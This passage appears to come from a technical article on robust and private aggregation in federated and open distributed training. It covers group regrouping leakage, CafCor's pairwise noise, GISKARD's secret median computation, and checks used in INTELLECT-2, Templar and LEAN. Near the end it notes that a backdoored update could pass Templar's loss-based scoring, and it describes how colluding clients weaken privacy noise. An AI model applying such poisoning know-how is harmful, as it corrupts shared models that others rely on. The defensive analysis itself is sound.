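Filtering whole groups also discards honest clients who happen to be grouped with an attacker. Velicheti and colleagues reduce this loss by regrouping the same updates several times and averaging the results. But each regrouping gives the server new equations about the same unknown updates. With 100 clients in 20 groups, the first grouping provides 20 equations and each later one adds up to 19 more, so six groupings can be enough for the server to work out every client's update exactly.

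### Noise that cancels between clients

CafCor, the training method that Allouah and colleagues built around CAF, lets the server see individual updates with noise added. It aims for differential privacy, which limits how much the updates can reveal about any one client's data. As in secure aggregation, each pair of clients shares a source of random numbers, and one adds what the other subtracts. But the noise has a limited size, so a filter can still find an attack that stands out above it. Each client also adds a little independent noise, which doesn't cancel.

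With 100 clients, each report contains 99 noise terms, one shared with each of the other clients. If each term has variance 1, the noise in a report has variance 99 per coordinate, and all of it cancels in the plain average. If the filter removes ten clients, the noise they shared with the remaining 90 no longer cancels, and the average of those 90 reports has a noise variance of 10/90 ≈ 0.11. Independent noise of the same strength would leave a variance of 99/90 = 1.1, about ten times as much.

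The filter works on the noisy reports, so it doesn't benefit from the cancellation. Its error bound grows with the spread of those reports, so stronger privacy makes an attacker's reports harder to detect. Corrupted clients can also tell the server which random numbers they shared, which lets it remove 10 of the 99 terms from each honest report. Making up for this takes more noise, which explains the drop in accuracy in the earlier MNIST test with collusion.

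Before training, every pair of clients must complete one exchange to set up the shared random numbers. Allouah and colleagues consider this negligible because it happens only once and the messages are small. But the number of pairs grows from 4,950 for a hundred clients to about 500 billion for a million phones, so the method suits a fixed group of organisations better than a keyboard app.

### Computing a median in secret

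A third approach hides the updates completely and runs the robust rule under cryptographic protection. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) does this without a central server. The participants form a tree of small committees. Each value reaches a committee in random-looking pieces, and the committee's members can calculate with them without learning the value.

Giskard computes an approximate coordinate-wise median by repeated counting. To find the median of values between −1 and 1, the committees first count how many are at most 0. If more than half are, the median is at or below 0, and the next count uses −0.5. After eleven counts, the median is known to within 0.001. The committees add noise to each count for privacy.

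Touat and colleagues tested the system with up to a million participants. It cut the maximum communication load per participant almost a thousandfold compared with the closest earlier system. It tolerates corruption of just under a quarter of participants.

A coordinate-wise median lacks a spectral filter's advantage in high dimensions. But it requires only sums and comparisons, whereas the filter requires the inner products between updates. For 100 clients and a million parameters, computing those inner products without revealing the updates would take about five billion protected multiplications before filtering could begin.

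The noise also makes Giskard a poor fit for small groups. Under the privacy measure it uses, the privacy losses from different coordinates add up. If a million coordinates share a total privacy budget of ρ = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2,300 clients. This hardly affects a vote among a million clients, but it would hide the result of a vote among a hundred.

### Runs that anyone can join

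Some groups now train language models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. The cost argument for phones doesn't apply to these runs, because one person may be able to register many machines. Two projects from 2025 checked contributions with methods other than robust averaging.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning. Outside contributors generated the model's practice answers, and separate training nodes used these to compute updates. A tool called TOPLOC recomputed some of the model's internal activations to confirm that an answer came from the right model. The contributors never sent gradients, so there were no untrusted updates to filter or aggregate.

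Templar accepted updates from strangers when it trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, measured the model's loss before and after applying a contributor's update, and paid contributors according to their scores over time. This tests whether an update is useful, which can't be determined from the variance of the updates. However, it requires extra computation for every update tested, and an update containing a backdoor could still score well if the backdoor leaves ordinary loss unchanged.

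Hu and colleagues designed LEAN for fine-tuning across phones and similar devices that hold very different data, and they assume that every participant is honest. They say they do so because corrupted clients are hard to tell from honest ones with unusual data, and they describe existing robust rules as brittle when clients' data differ.

LEAN also removes the step where a filter would normally act. Its server keeps a library of small adapter pieces, and each client takes a few, trains them and returns them without any averaging between clients. The finished adapter is the average of everything in the library, so a single client that returned enormous values could ruin it unless the server checked each returned piece.
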